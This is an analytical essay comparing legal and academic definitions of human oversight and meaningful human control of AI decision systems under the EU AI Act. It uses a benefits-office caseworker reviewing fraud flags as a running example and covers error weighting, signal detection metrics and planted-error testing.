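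Baum and Laux use this conclusion to compare two laws. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate, but a person who approves everything unread could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Baum and Laux read this as requiring a switch that someone is ready and able to use. A well-prepared overseer on the loop may therefore protect people better than someone in the loop who approves decisions with little attention.

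That comparison is sound, but it does not support the general conclusion. A person who clicks without reading is not overseeing anything, and neither is a person asleep in front of a dashboard. These cases show that having a role is not enough for oversight, but not that a gate is the wrong kind of role. A caseworker acting as a gate might have an hour for each flag, read the whole file, and reject nearly every wrong one. She would be prepared, monitor what the software produces, and greatly reduce the harm by rejecting flags, so she seems to fit the third definition word for word.

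Regulators and researchers often use the term more widely too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints in the loop and monitoring on the loop as types of human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), does the same in a non-binding guide to Article 14. The agency usually recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-risk systems and is wary of leaving one on the loop, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In one of its examples, which resembles the benefits office, software proposes how much aid a family should get and an official must validate each amount.

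AESIA and Baum and Laux seem to give opposite advice partly because they define "on the loop" differently. AESIA means that a person reviews an action after the system has carried it out, while Baum and Laux also include a veto beforehand. AESIA also assumes that people in both roles do their jobs, whereas Baum and Laux compare effective on-the-loop oversight with ineffective prior approval. If both people are equally careful, requiring approval before each action protects at least as well against harm that is hard to undo. But it causes delay, and AESIA concedes that a human often cannot approve every action when the volume is high.

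### Separating oversight from control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight differently, by timing and organisational level. They start from research on company boards, which describes control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as monitoring what others do without taking part. For them, control is technical or operational, works before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, corrects them, or gives people an incentive to avoid them in future. They call the two together "supervision".

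Manheim and Homewood class the human in the loop as a form of control and the human on the loop as "active oversight", so in both schemes approving outputs is not in itself oversight. Both sources also warn that a person whose job is to tick a box provides only the appearance of oversight.

They part company over the other arrangements that an office might use:

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
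|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must approve every stopped payment. | In the loop | Control |
| A supervisor watches payments stop and can intervene in time. | On the loop, synchronous | Active oversight, which triggers control when the supervisor intervenes |
| An auditor reviews last month's cases and has the software adjusted. | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight after the event |
| A manager caps the number of payments the software may stop in a day. | On the loop, anticipatory, if the manager can revise the cap | Control |
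| The office is liable for wrongly stopped payments. | Outside the scheme | Oversight |

Some of these differences are only about words. The manager's cap limits the damage on a bad day, whatever it is called. But whether an overseer must be able to intervene would matter in a law. Manheim and Homewood count "passive" oversight, such as reports of accidents and near misses, even if the people who compile the reports cannot stop anything, whereas Baum and Laux require the power to intervene. An office that kept an excellent record of its errors but could not halt the software would have oversight only in Manheim and Homewood's sense. Article 14(4) is closer to Baum and Laux because it includes powers to override and to stop.

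Manheim and Homewood's scheme also needs an exception for real-time monitoring, because that is what many people mean by "oversight". Someone who monitors a system while it runs is not acting after the event, and usually works at an operational level. Manheim and Homewood's general definition should therefore exclude such monitoring, yet they classify it as active oversight. Baum and Laux can include it without an exception, which is a point in favour of defining the role by its effect on the process instead of its timing.

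### The two-person check in Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) of the AI Act is hard to reconcile with the claim that overseers are always on the loop. If a football stadium uses face recognition to spot banned supporters, two people must confirm each identification before the stadium acts on it. Both people are in the loop, because the supporter gets in if either of them does nothing.

Lawmakers nevertheless put this rule in an article headed "Human oversight", and in the Act's preamble they describe it as "an enhanced human oversight requirement" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*). Article 14(4)(b) is another sign that the Act expects overseers to be part of the decision. Under the European Commission's text of that provision, overseers should be aware of automation bias, "in particular" where a system gives recommendations for decisions that people take, and the person most likely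 to trust a recommendation too much is the one deciding whether to follow it.

Baum and Laux do not discuss Article 14(5), but their paper suggests several replies. The first is that they say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, so they can recommend a narrower use of "oversight" than the one lawmakers chose. That is a fair defence of a proposal about terminology, but it is less help to an inspector, who has to apply the Act as it stands.

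Baum and Laux also point out that one person can hold two roles. In their example, the driver of a self-driving car is in the loop when choosing a destination, because the car cannot set one by itself, and on the loop while the car drives, because the driver can take over. Similarly, a stadium employee might confirm matches and also be able to shut the system down when the cameras malfunction. They recognise that combining roles is risky, because people who run a process may lose the distance they need to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to show people where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

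The reply works for the driver and the employee with the stop button because each of them does two different things. It does not work for someone whose only task is to confirm or reject matches. When that person rejects a false match, the same act stops the match from going forward and prevents the harm, so there is no second act that could make the person an overseer.

Baum and Laux's other reply is that a causal role is never sufficient for oversight. The two-person check illustrates this. According to the preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Two inattentive employees could meet those conditions by each clicking a button. But this shows only that a gate can fail to provide oversight, and Article 14(5) presupposes that a gate can also provide it.

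The words "in addition" in Article 14(5) most naturally mean that the check supplements the other oversight measures, not that it is an extra safeguard on top of oversight. The preamble's phrase also counts against the second reading. It is better to keep the distinction between gates and switches but give up the claim that only a switch can be oversight.

### Where a process begins and ends

Baum and Laux could also answer the stadium case by dividing up the process differently. If the process ends when the software reports a match, the two employees are outside it but override the false matches, so they are on the loop.

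This saves the claim but leaves it nearly empty. By the same reasoning, the caseworker would count as a switch, because the software produces flags without her and she can reject them. So would almost anyone who must approve what a machine proposes. The sign-off counted as a gate only because the process was assumed to run until the decision took effect.

Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on the process being considered, so a driver can have several roles in the same car. The car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for route choice and, if able to adjust the braking thresholds in advance, an anticipatory overseer for emergency braking.

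Sometimes an inspector has to divide the process to classify the human's role. Suppose the benefits software stops payments automatically when it is very confident and sends the other flags to the caseworker. Across all the office's decisions, she is neither a gate nor a switch, because some payments stop without her and others stop only if she approves. The inspector therefore has to treat the two streams as separate processes.

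Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line where a human inspector rejects defective goods. A manager can describe this as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management, and add that it can affect how people run the system in practice. They insist only that the company state clearly what the supervision is for and how it works.

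Leaving the choice to management is risky when a legal duty depends on it. The benefits office could tell the data protection authority that the caseworker takes every decision, so the decisions are not solely automated. It could also tell the AI Act inspector that she stands outside the software and corrects it. Both descriptions would be accurate, with no change to her work.

In the SCHUFA case, a credit agency calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans. As Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, rather than just preparation for the lender's decision, if the lender draws strongly on the score.

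A regulator could limit this redescription by fixing the end of the process in advance. For decisions about people, a sensible end point is when something changes for the person, such as when the payment stops or the steward turns the supporter away. The inspector then asks what would happen at that point if the human did nothing. To change its category, an organisation would have to change the arrangement itself, for instance by replacing approval with a veto, rather than just redraw the diagram. The test would not settle every case, and SCHUFA shows that an earlier step sometimes deserves scrutiny too, but it would stop the organisation from choosing the end point to its own advantage.

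### Classifying the caseworker

By this test, the caseworker is in the loop for stopped payments, no matter how briefly she looks at each flag. She is out of the loop for claims the software does not flag, because she never sees them. She is not on the loop for the software as a whole, because she cannot switch it off or change how it works.

The office could give her a second role in addition to the first. If she noticed that the software often flags people who have just moved house, and could get it adjusted through a weekly meeting, she would also be on the loop, asynchronously. Alternatively, a team leader with no cases of their own could compare her rejections with the results of the planted-flag check and suspend the software if too many errors got through. The team leader would have the critical distance that Baum and Laux want, and could judge an error rate across hundreds of cases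 more easily than someone working on a single file.

None of these roles guarantees an independent judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own view and then compare it with the machine's output from people whose view of the case is shaped by the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score against separate knowledge of the defendant is in the first group. A clinician who learned which patients are in danger through years of using a warning system is closer to the second, and may miss the same things the system misses even when overriding it. The caseworker's judgement could also come to depend on the software if its risk score is the first thing she sees in every file.

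Under the third definition, she is an overseer if she is in a position to reduce the risk "substantially". Baum and Laux set no threshold for judging her 6 catches out of 30, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough without an agreed measure of what is safe.

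## Defining oversight by the harm it prevents

Under a definition by effect, human oversight is effective if the people involved reduce the harm that the AI system would otherwise do, whether they are in the loop or on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses such a definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. The EDPS offers this as a working definition, not as an interpretation of the law.

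The best argument for defining oversight by its effect is that the definition matches the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14(2) of the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks. A benefits caseworker who approves 300 flags without reading them still fills her causal role, but the same payments stop as would have stopped without her. Under this definition, she provides no effective oversight, whatever title the benefits office gives her.

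The office is also free to choose the means. It could give her more time, hire a second reader, or replace her approval with a veto and a good dashboard, and any of these would count as oversight if it prevented the harm. This definition also lets us recognize when a human makes things worse, which a definition by causal role does not. Reviewers sometimes override correct AI outputs, so adding a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

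### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, laid much of the groundwork. They call their approach "objective-first". They take reducing risk to be the main objective of oversight, then work out what a person needs in order to achieve it. An overseer is effective, on their account, if and only if the person has all of the following:

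- causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it;
- self-control: they can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Oversight can lack just one of these conditions. Someone whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power, as does an adviser without authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose self-control in the relevant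 sense if the job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander. A racist who oversees university admissions software could meet the first three conditions and deliberately lower the rankings of applicants of colour.

The conditions help diagnose why oversight fails. The caseworker has causal power over each flag, though not over the software. Her epistemic access is doubtful at 90 seconds a file, her attention may fade by the 250th flag, and a target for files closed per hour could give her a reason to stop looking for errors. Sterz and colleagues find that, among other factors, time pressure, exhaustion and automation bias reduce effectiveness, while training, expertise and good job design increase it. If she misses most of the wrong flags, the office can look for the condition that fails and spend its money there, since training, for example, will not help much if she cannot open the claimant's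 file.

Most of Article 14(4) fits this scheme. The abilities to override and stop the system concern causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output concern epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find the Act's list poorly organised, with a very concrete stop button next to a vague demand for understanding. They also note that the list mentions the system's output but omits its input. A caseworker might read a risk score correctly without knowing that the software calculated it from an old address. Little in the Act corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates conduct and not motives.

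The four conditions are meant to reduce risk, but they all describe the overseer rather than the results. Results matter indirectly, through the word "sufficient", because Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to achieve the overseer's objectives. They keep this vague deliberately, since an assembly robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of intervention and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if the person is effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. A court that adopted the four conditions would still have to look at how many errors the caseworker catches and decide whether that is enough.

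### From one overseer to a whole arrangement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes results in its definition of oversight. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, described in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025). Baum and Laux co-wrote the framework with others.

Under this definition, human oversight is a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary, with the aim of sufficiently reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. Its effectiveness is judged "by the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". Monitoring and intervening with that aim therefore still counts as oversight if it fails to reduce the risks, just as a treatment that fails is still a treatment. This fits Article 14(1),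 which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, implying that oversight can also be ineffective. Strictly speaking, a definition by effect defines only effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues similarly concede that their account is less helpful for deciding whether an activity is human oversight at all.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways of reducing harm, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the human and the system together do better than either would alone. The caseworker's job is error detection. A law that required synergy would set a much higher standard, because her decisions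 with the software would have to be better than both the software's own decisions and those of a colleague working without it.

The framework also covers people other than the one using the software. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the benefits office, the caseworker would work in the real-time layer, correcting individual outputs before they do harm. An analyst who notices a pattern in the software's errors and has the software adjusted would work in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who can insist on retraining the software when it breaches the rules would work in the compliance layer.

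An inspector should therefore measure how the whole arrangement affects claimants. Suppose the analyst's correction removes 15 of the 30 wrong flags before the caseworker sees them, and those 15 were the easiest to catch. She will now catch fewer wrong flags, and perhaps a smaller share of them, but fewer claimants will lose their money. If the inspector counted only her catches, the office would look worse after the improvement.

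Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, covering the task, the overseers, the information they receive and the interventions they can make. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each rely on the other. Finding this before the system goes live is useful, but the trials did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

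### Counting the caseworker's errors

Suppose the office trains the caseworker, and she now rejects 12 of the day's 30 wrong flags instead of 6. She also rejects 9 of the 270 correct flags, so nine people keep money they are not entitled to. Her effect is the difference between these results and those of an office that stops a payment on every flag.

Without her, the office wrongly stops 30 payments and misses no fraud among the flagged claims. With her, it wrongly stops 18 payments and misses 9 frauds, so a full day of her work reduces the number of errors from 30 to 27.

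But the errors are not equally bad. A wrongly stopped payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a missed fraud costs the office money that it may later recover. If a wrongful stop counts five times as much as a missed fraud, the harm without the caseworker is 30 × 5 = 150. With her, it is 18 × 5 + 9 = 99, about a third less. Someone who worried more about fraud could weight the errors the other way and conclude that she adds to the harm.

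| Weight of a wrongful stop | Weight of a missed fraud | Harm without her | Harm with her | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 27 | −10% |
| 5 | 1 | 150 | 99 | −34% |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 36 | +20% |

She prevents 12 wrongful stops but causes 9 frauds to be missed, so she reduces harm if a wrongful stop is more than three-quarters as bad as a missed fraud. Most people would probably accept that it is, but no study of her work could establish it. Novak and Reyes could agree on every count in the table and still disagree about whether her oversight is effective, because they disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Whoever applies the definition should therefore fix the weights before the test, because an office that chose them afterwards could usually find some that made it pass.

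The AI Act gives only limited help with the weights, because Article 14(2) refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and money lost to fraud does not obviously belong under any of these. If only wrongful stops counted, the caseworker would reduce the harm from 30 to 18, and a caseworker who rejected every flag would reduce it to zero but make the software useless. A workable definition has to include the harm that overseers cause by intervening. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by requiring overseers to consider other people's interests, and Gaube and colleagues' account of synergy includes the risks that human intervention introduces.

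### Telling poor judgement from caution

The caseworker still misses 18 wrong flags. She may be unable to tell them from the correct ones, or she may suspect they are wrong but be reluctant to overrule the software. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating these explanations with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish a signal from background noise.

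The theory assumes that each file gives the caseworker some evidence that the flag is wrong. Files with wrong flags give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct flags look wrong and vice versa. She rejects a flag when the evidence passes a threshold, which is called her criterion. Her sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are for her. More time or better files may improve her sensitivity, whereas a manager who criticises her for every missed fraud is likely to change her criterion.

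*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. They use two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong flags she rejects: 12/30, or 40%.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct flags she rejects: 9/270, or 3.3%.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −1.83. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are then:

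d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.25 + 1.83 = 1.58

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.83) = 1.04

Her d′ of 1.58 means that she can tell wrong flags from correct ones moderately well. At zero, she would reject both at the same rate. Her c is positive, which means that she is reluctant to reject flags, whereas zero would mean no leaning either way. So she misses many wrong flags partly because she demands strong evidence before she overrules the software.

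Some reluctance makes sense, since nine flags in ten are correct. The paper also gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no separate reward, it comes to:

β* = (correct flags ÷ wrong flags) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With the five-to-one weighting, the threshold is 9 × 1/5 = 1.8, so she should reject a flag once the evidence in the file is 1.8 times as likely to come from a wrong flag as from a correct one. Her actual threshold works out to about 5.2. If she lowered it to 1.8 without getting better at reading files, then under the model she would reject about 20 of the 30 wrong flags and 33 of the 270 correct ones, and the weighted harm would fall from 99 to about 83.

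But her errors would rise to 43, more than the software makes by itself. An inspector who counted errors would conclude that the office should go back to the old threshold or remove her, while one who used the five-to-one weighting would conclude that her work was the best she could do at her present skill. The two counts would conflict even without the bell-shaped curves, though the exact predictions depend on them.

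Overall accuracy can also hide a difference between two people. A colleague who rejected only 4 of the wrong flags and 1 of the correct ones would make 26 + 1 = 27 errors, the same as the caseworker, and have almost the same sensitivity, 1.57. But the colleague would be far more reluctant to overrule the software, and the weighted harm would be 131 instead of 99. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about this problem when evaluating AI tools. The design of a tool can change how much evidence its users require, and a study that reports only accuracy or agreement with the AI will miss the change. A compliance test should therefore report hits and false alarms separately.

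Signal detection theory also applies to unfair outputs, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. Suppose the software flags recent immigrants twice as often as other claimants. That is unfair in itself by one standard, but by another it is unfair only if more of the flags on immigrants are wrong. Until the office picks a standard, nobody can say whether a caseworker who lets such a flag through has missed anything.

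### Whether an inspector can test for effectiveness

The main objection to definitions by effect is that authorities cannot realistically test for compliance with them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* sets out the difficulty by comparing a checklist with an experiment. With a checklist, an auditor might quickly confirm that the overseer has received training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button, but a trained overseer may miss the same errors as an untrained one. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded which bad outputs the overseers noticed and whether they overrode them correctly.

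Experiments of this sort are expensive and need people who can design and interpret studies of human behaviour. A result from one office may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the experiments, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result worthless. Small businesses might avoid AI because they could not be sure of complying. But if the standard stays vague, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially where auditors accept a justification that the organisation made up afterwards.

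A second difficulty is that a test needs correct answers to compare the overseer's decisions with. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, for example, a provider may have built its software around one interpretation of fairness, and it is unclear whether the employer's overseer must follow it. The accepted answer may also change over time. Without a stable answer, it is hard to prove that an overseer made a mistake because they trusted the machine, and Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now.

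These are serious objections to making every organisation prove that its overseers reduce harm, but they have much less force where somebody eventually finds out the right answer. A full investigation or an appeal can usually establish whether a benefits claim was fraudulent, so the office can build up a set of files with known answers. An employer, by contrast, rarely learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Overseers whose task is to shut a system down in an emergency raise another problem, because years may pass without one. The office would have to use drills to estimate how much these overseers reduce the likelihood of a disaster.

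The compliance paper suggests using both methods, adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This is sensible as long as a completed checklist does not automatically count as a clear result. Otherwise, the organisations with the best paperwork would never face an experiment. An authority could instead require experiments where the possible harm is severe and known answers are available, and accept checklists elsewhere as weaker evidence.

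Supporters of definitions by effect can also reply that the law need not contain the test, since technical standards often turn a general aim into a procedure that a laboratory can carry out. Sterz and colleagues see a danger in relying on standards, because a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, and in a dispute a court may still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. A standard drafted without a clear idea of effectiveness may not survive in court, so regulation needs both a definition and a test.

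### The European and international drafts

The European standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so it does not give companies any presumption that they comply with the Act. BSI released the British edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 30 July 2026. DIN released the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. DIN also publishes the German edition's contents list.

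According to DIN, the document provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a software firm is a more typical reader than a benefits office. A separate group of definitions covers terms related to human oversight, which the AI Act does not define.

The main chapter begins with objectives and then connects oversight to risk management. Its headings there include the identification of risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". The measures come in three categories:

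- retrospective review;
- intervention triggered by an alert;
- continuous monitoring.

By including the first category, the drafters count review after the event as human oversight. Their definition is broader than one limited to people who can step in before the harm occurs, and it would cover an auditor who examines last month's stopped payments.

Separate headings cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The functions for intervening are to disregard an output, override it, reverse it, and bring the system into a safe state. All four appear in Article 14(4), but the draft gives each its own clause. A separate clause on reversal could give successful appeals the clear place they lack in Baum and Laux's scheme. Remote biometric identification also has its own clauses, including one to prevent the use of unreviewed identifications and one to keep reviewers independent.

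A heading does not show what a provider has to do. "Testing for automation bias" could introduce an experiment with a pass mark, a recommendation to run one, or a duty to document whatever the provider chose to do. A pass mark would partly answer the compliance objection by giving inspectors the kind of test that critics say is missing, though only for one cause of missed errors. A duty to document would leave inspectors with little more than a checklist. The standard may supply tests, but its topics are not evidence that it will.

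The international counterpart is ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which DIN lists as a draft standard. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period closed on 16 February 2026.

Its scope statement covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which the drafters together call human oversight. Manheim and Homewood separate control from oversight and use "supervision" for the combination. A company that followed both would have to translate between the two sets of terms. The caseworker who must approve a flag and the team leader who monitors the error rate could both plausibly count as human oversight under the international wording. That wording names activities but sets no level of results, so it does not define oversight by its effect.

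The documents also differ in purpose. The ISO/IEC document offers guidance to all types of organisation, across the whole life of a system. The European draft includes requirements, and its informative annex matches them to the AI Act. Following the international guidance might well improve an organisation's oversight, but would not create a presumption that it had complied with EU law.

None of this will help much in the short term, because the duties for uses such as recruitment do not apply until December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, until then, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A benefits office buying software now could write a minimum hit rate into its contract, and a maximum false-alarm rate so that the supplier could not meet the minimum by encouraging staff to reject everything.

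### Planting errors to test the overseer

Spain's guide to Article 14 contains the most concrete proposal for a test. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether people notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and to train staff. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, flag it and give the correct dose. In another, it proposes an amount of family aid that does not match the family's income and needs.

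AESIA revised the guide on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it once the EU approved its amendments to the AI Act. Some of the guide's references are also out of date. It refers to an earlier European draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers only logging, and human oversight is in Part 3.

Planted errors answer much of the objection that correct answers are missing, because the testers know which outputs are wrong. They also divide the work in a way that suits the Act. The software firm cannot know how tired the benefits office's staff are, and the office may not be able to make the software produce realistic mistakes. With a forced error mode, the firm supplies the mistakes and the office tests its own staff. AESIA also wants the system to record the action it proposed and the action the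 person finally took, so the office would have the data to calculate hits and false alarms.

However, AESIA limits the mode to test environments, because planted errors in live use could cause real errors. Staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. The benefits office could reduce this problem by mixing fictitious claimants' files into the normal queue, since no real person would lose money if the caseworker approved one. There is no equally safe way to plant errors in an insulin pump that a patient is using.

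The test also has to be large enough. If the caseworker catches 12 of 30 planted errors in a day, her true hit rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58% (the 95% confidence interval), so an inspector could not tell whether she met a minimum of 50%. If she caught 120 of 300, the range would narrow to between 35% and 46%, and she would clearly have failed. Planting 300 errors at the normal rate of 30 a day would take ten working days. Planting them faster would make wrong flags more common than usual and might make her more suspicious than she normally is.

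Finally, planted errors test only how well she catches the kinds of mistake the testers thought of. The office could also check real decisions by picking 50 of her approved flags at random each week and having an experienced colleague spend an hour reviewing each one. At her present hit rate, about three of the 50 would be wrong. The reviews would take more than a week of the colleague's time, so the office would need to hire someone or accept a smaller sample and a less certain result.

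## Defining control by human reasons and responsibility

Suppose the benefits software flags people for fraud mainly because they have recently moved house. In the records it learned from, people who committed fraud moved often, so most of its flags are correct. Then the city demolishes a housing estate, two thousand honest tenants have to move that month, and the software flags nearly all of them. Counting its errors a month earlier would not have revealed the problem, because the software was usually right, though for a bad reason.

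Under a definition by reasons, people control a system if it responds to their reasons for wanting it to act one way or another, and if someone can fairly answer for what it does. The leading version comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to give "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, a clear meaning. They describe an image classifier that always told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

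The other argument for this definition is that it would be unfair to blame someone who, like the hurried caseworker, can intervene but lacks the time or information to do so sensibly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts might also struggle to hold such a person responsible, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Counting errors does not solve this problem, because an office could halve its wrongful stops and still employ nobody who understands the remaining ones well enough to answer for them.

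### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else implanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they can apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

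The first question leads to a condition they call tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate people from the result. They take the test from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. For example, a television viewer sees a player win what appears to be this year's Wimbledon final and switches off. Rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing last year's final, which the same player won. The player then wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that the player won this year is true, but they would have held it even if the player had lost, so it is not knowledge.

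For the benefits office, tracking comes to three conditional statements:

- If a claimant were honest, the payment would continue.
- If a claimant were committing fraud, the payment would stop.
- If the office had good reason to treat some claims differently, its decisions would change to match.

No real system satisfies these conditions every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software that works with probabilities can qualify, and they suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

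The second condition, tracing, extends the familiar idea that responsibility can go back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink before driving. With a machine, the earlier choice may belong to a designer or a manager. Tracing requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who meets two requirements:

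- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

At least one person must meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody is in control of the weapon in this case, even though neither group has acted maliciously.

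### Near and distant reasons

A single action usually has many reasons. A driver may want a self-driving car to steer right in order to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, or do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. Near, or "proximal", reasons are simple and close in time to the action, while distant, or "distal", reasons include general plans. The scale can also include the reasons of lawmakers, road designers and society at large.

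Mecacci and Santoni de Sio contrast this with a standard model from traffic psychology, in which a driver plans the route, manoeuvres through traffic and operates the pedals and wheel. On that model, a passenger who only picks a destination might count as controlling the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this notion of control is too weak, because the car could reach the destination in ways the passenger would never accept.

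They suggest that the car should act on a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) recounts their example of Lucy, who takes the wheel on the way home and fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her wish to drive conflicts with her plan to arrive safely. By this definition, a car that overrides Lucy is under better human control than one that obeys her.

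Benefits software can also respond well to near reasons but badly to distant ones. It might correctly detect that a claimant declared a few euros too little income and stop a month's payment because of it. Few people who want the office to pay claimants what the law entitles them to would want that result.

### Control without anyone watching

Neither condition requires a person to look at each output, or even to be present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. They add that engineers can improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road where it never meets any. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a car can have more autonomy and be under more human control at the same time, if it responds to the right plans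 of designers and lawmakers.

Conversely, a system can lack meaningful human control even when a person approves everything it does. Suppose 15 of the day's 30 wrong flags concern people who have just moved. The trained caseworker rejects 12 of the 30, but none of these 15, because the file does not show that the move was genuine. She catches 40% of the wrong flags overall, but 80% of those for people who have not moved and none of those for people who have. Once the software has flagged a recent mover, being honest makes no difference to whether the payment stops, so the office fails the tracking condition for that group.

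It may also fail the tracing condition, even though several people are involved:

| Person | Understands the software's limits? | Accepts responsibility for its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | No, she sees only the file and a score. | Yes, for the flags she approves |
| Supplier's engineer | Yes | No, the engineer expects caseworkers to catch the errors. |
| Office manager | No, the manager relies on the supplier's brochure. | No, the manager regards wrongful stops as caseworkers' mistakes. |

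A second office might use software that stops a payment only if tax records show wages the claimant did not declare. The manager knows the records can be two months out of date, so the software waits for a second record and checks any evidence the claimant sends. The manager tests it regularly, can have the rules changed within days, and publicly answers for wrongful stops. Nobody reviews individual cases. This office could meet both conditions, but that would not prove it was in control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the conditions as necessary, not sufficient. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to use them as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees, and by those criteria the second office does much better than the first.

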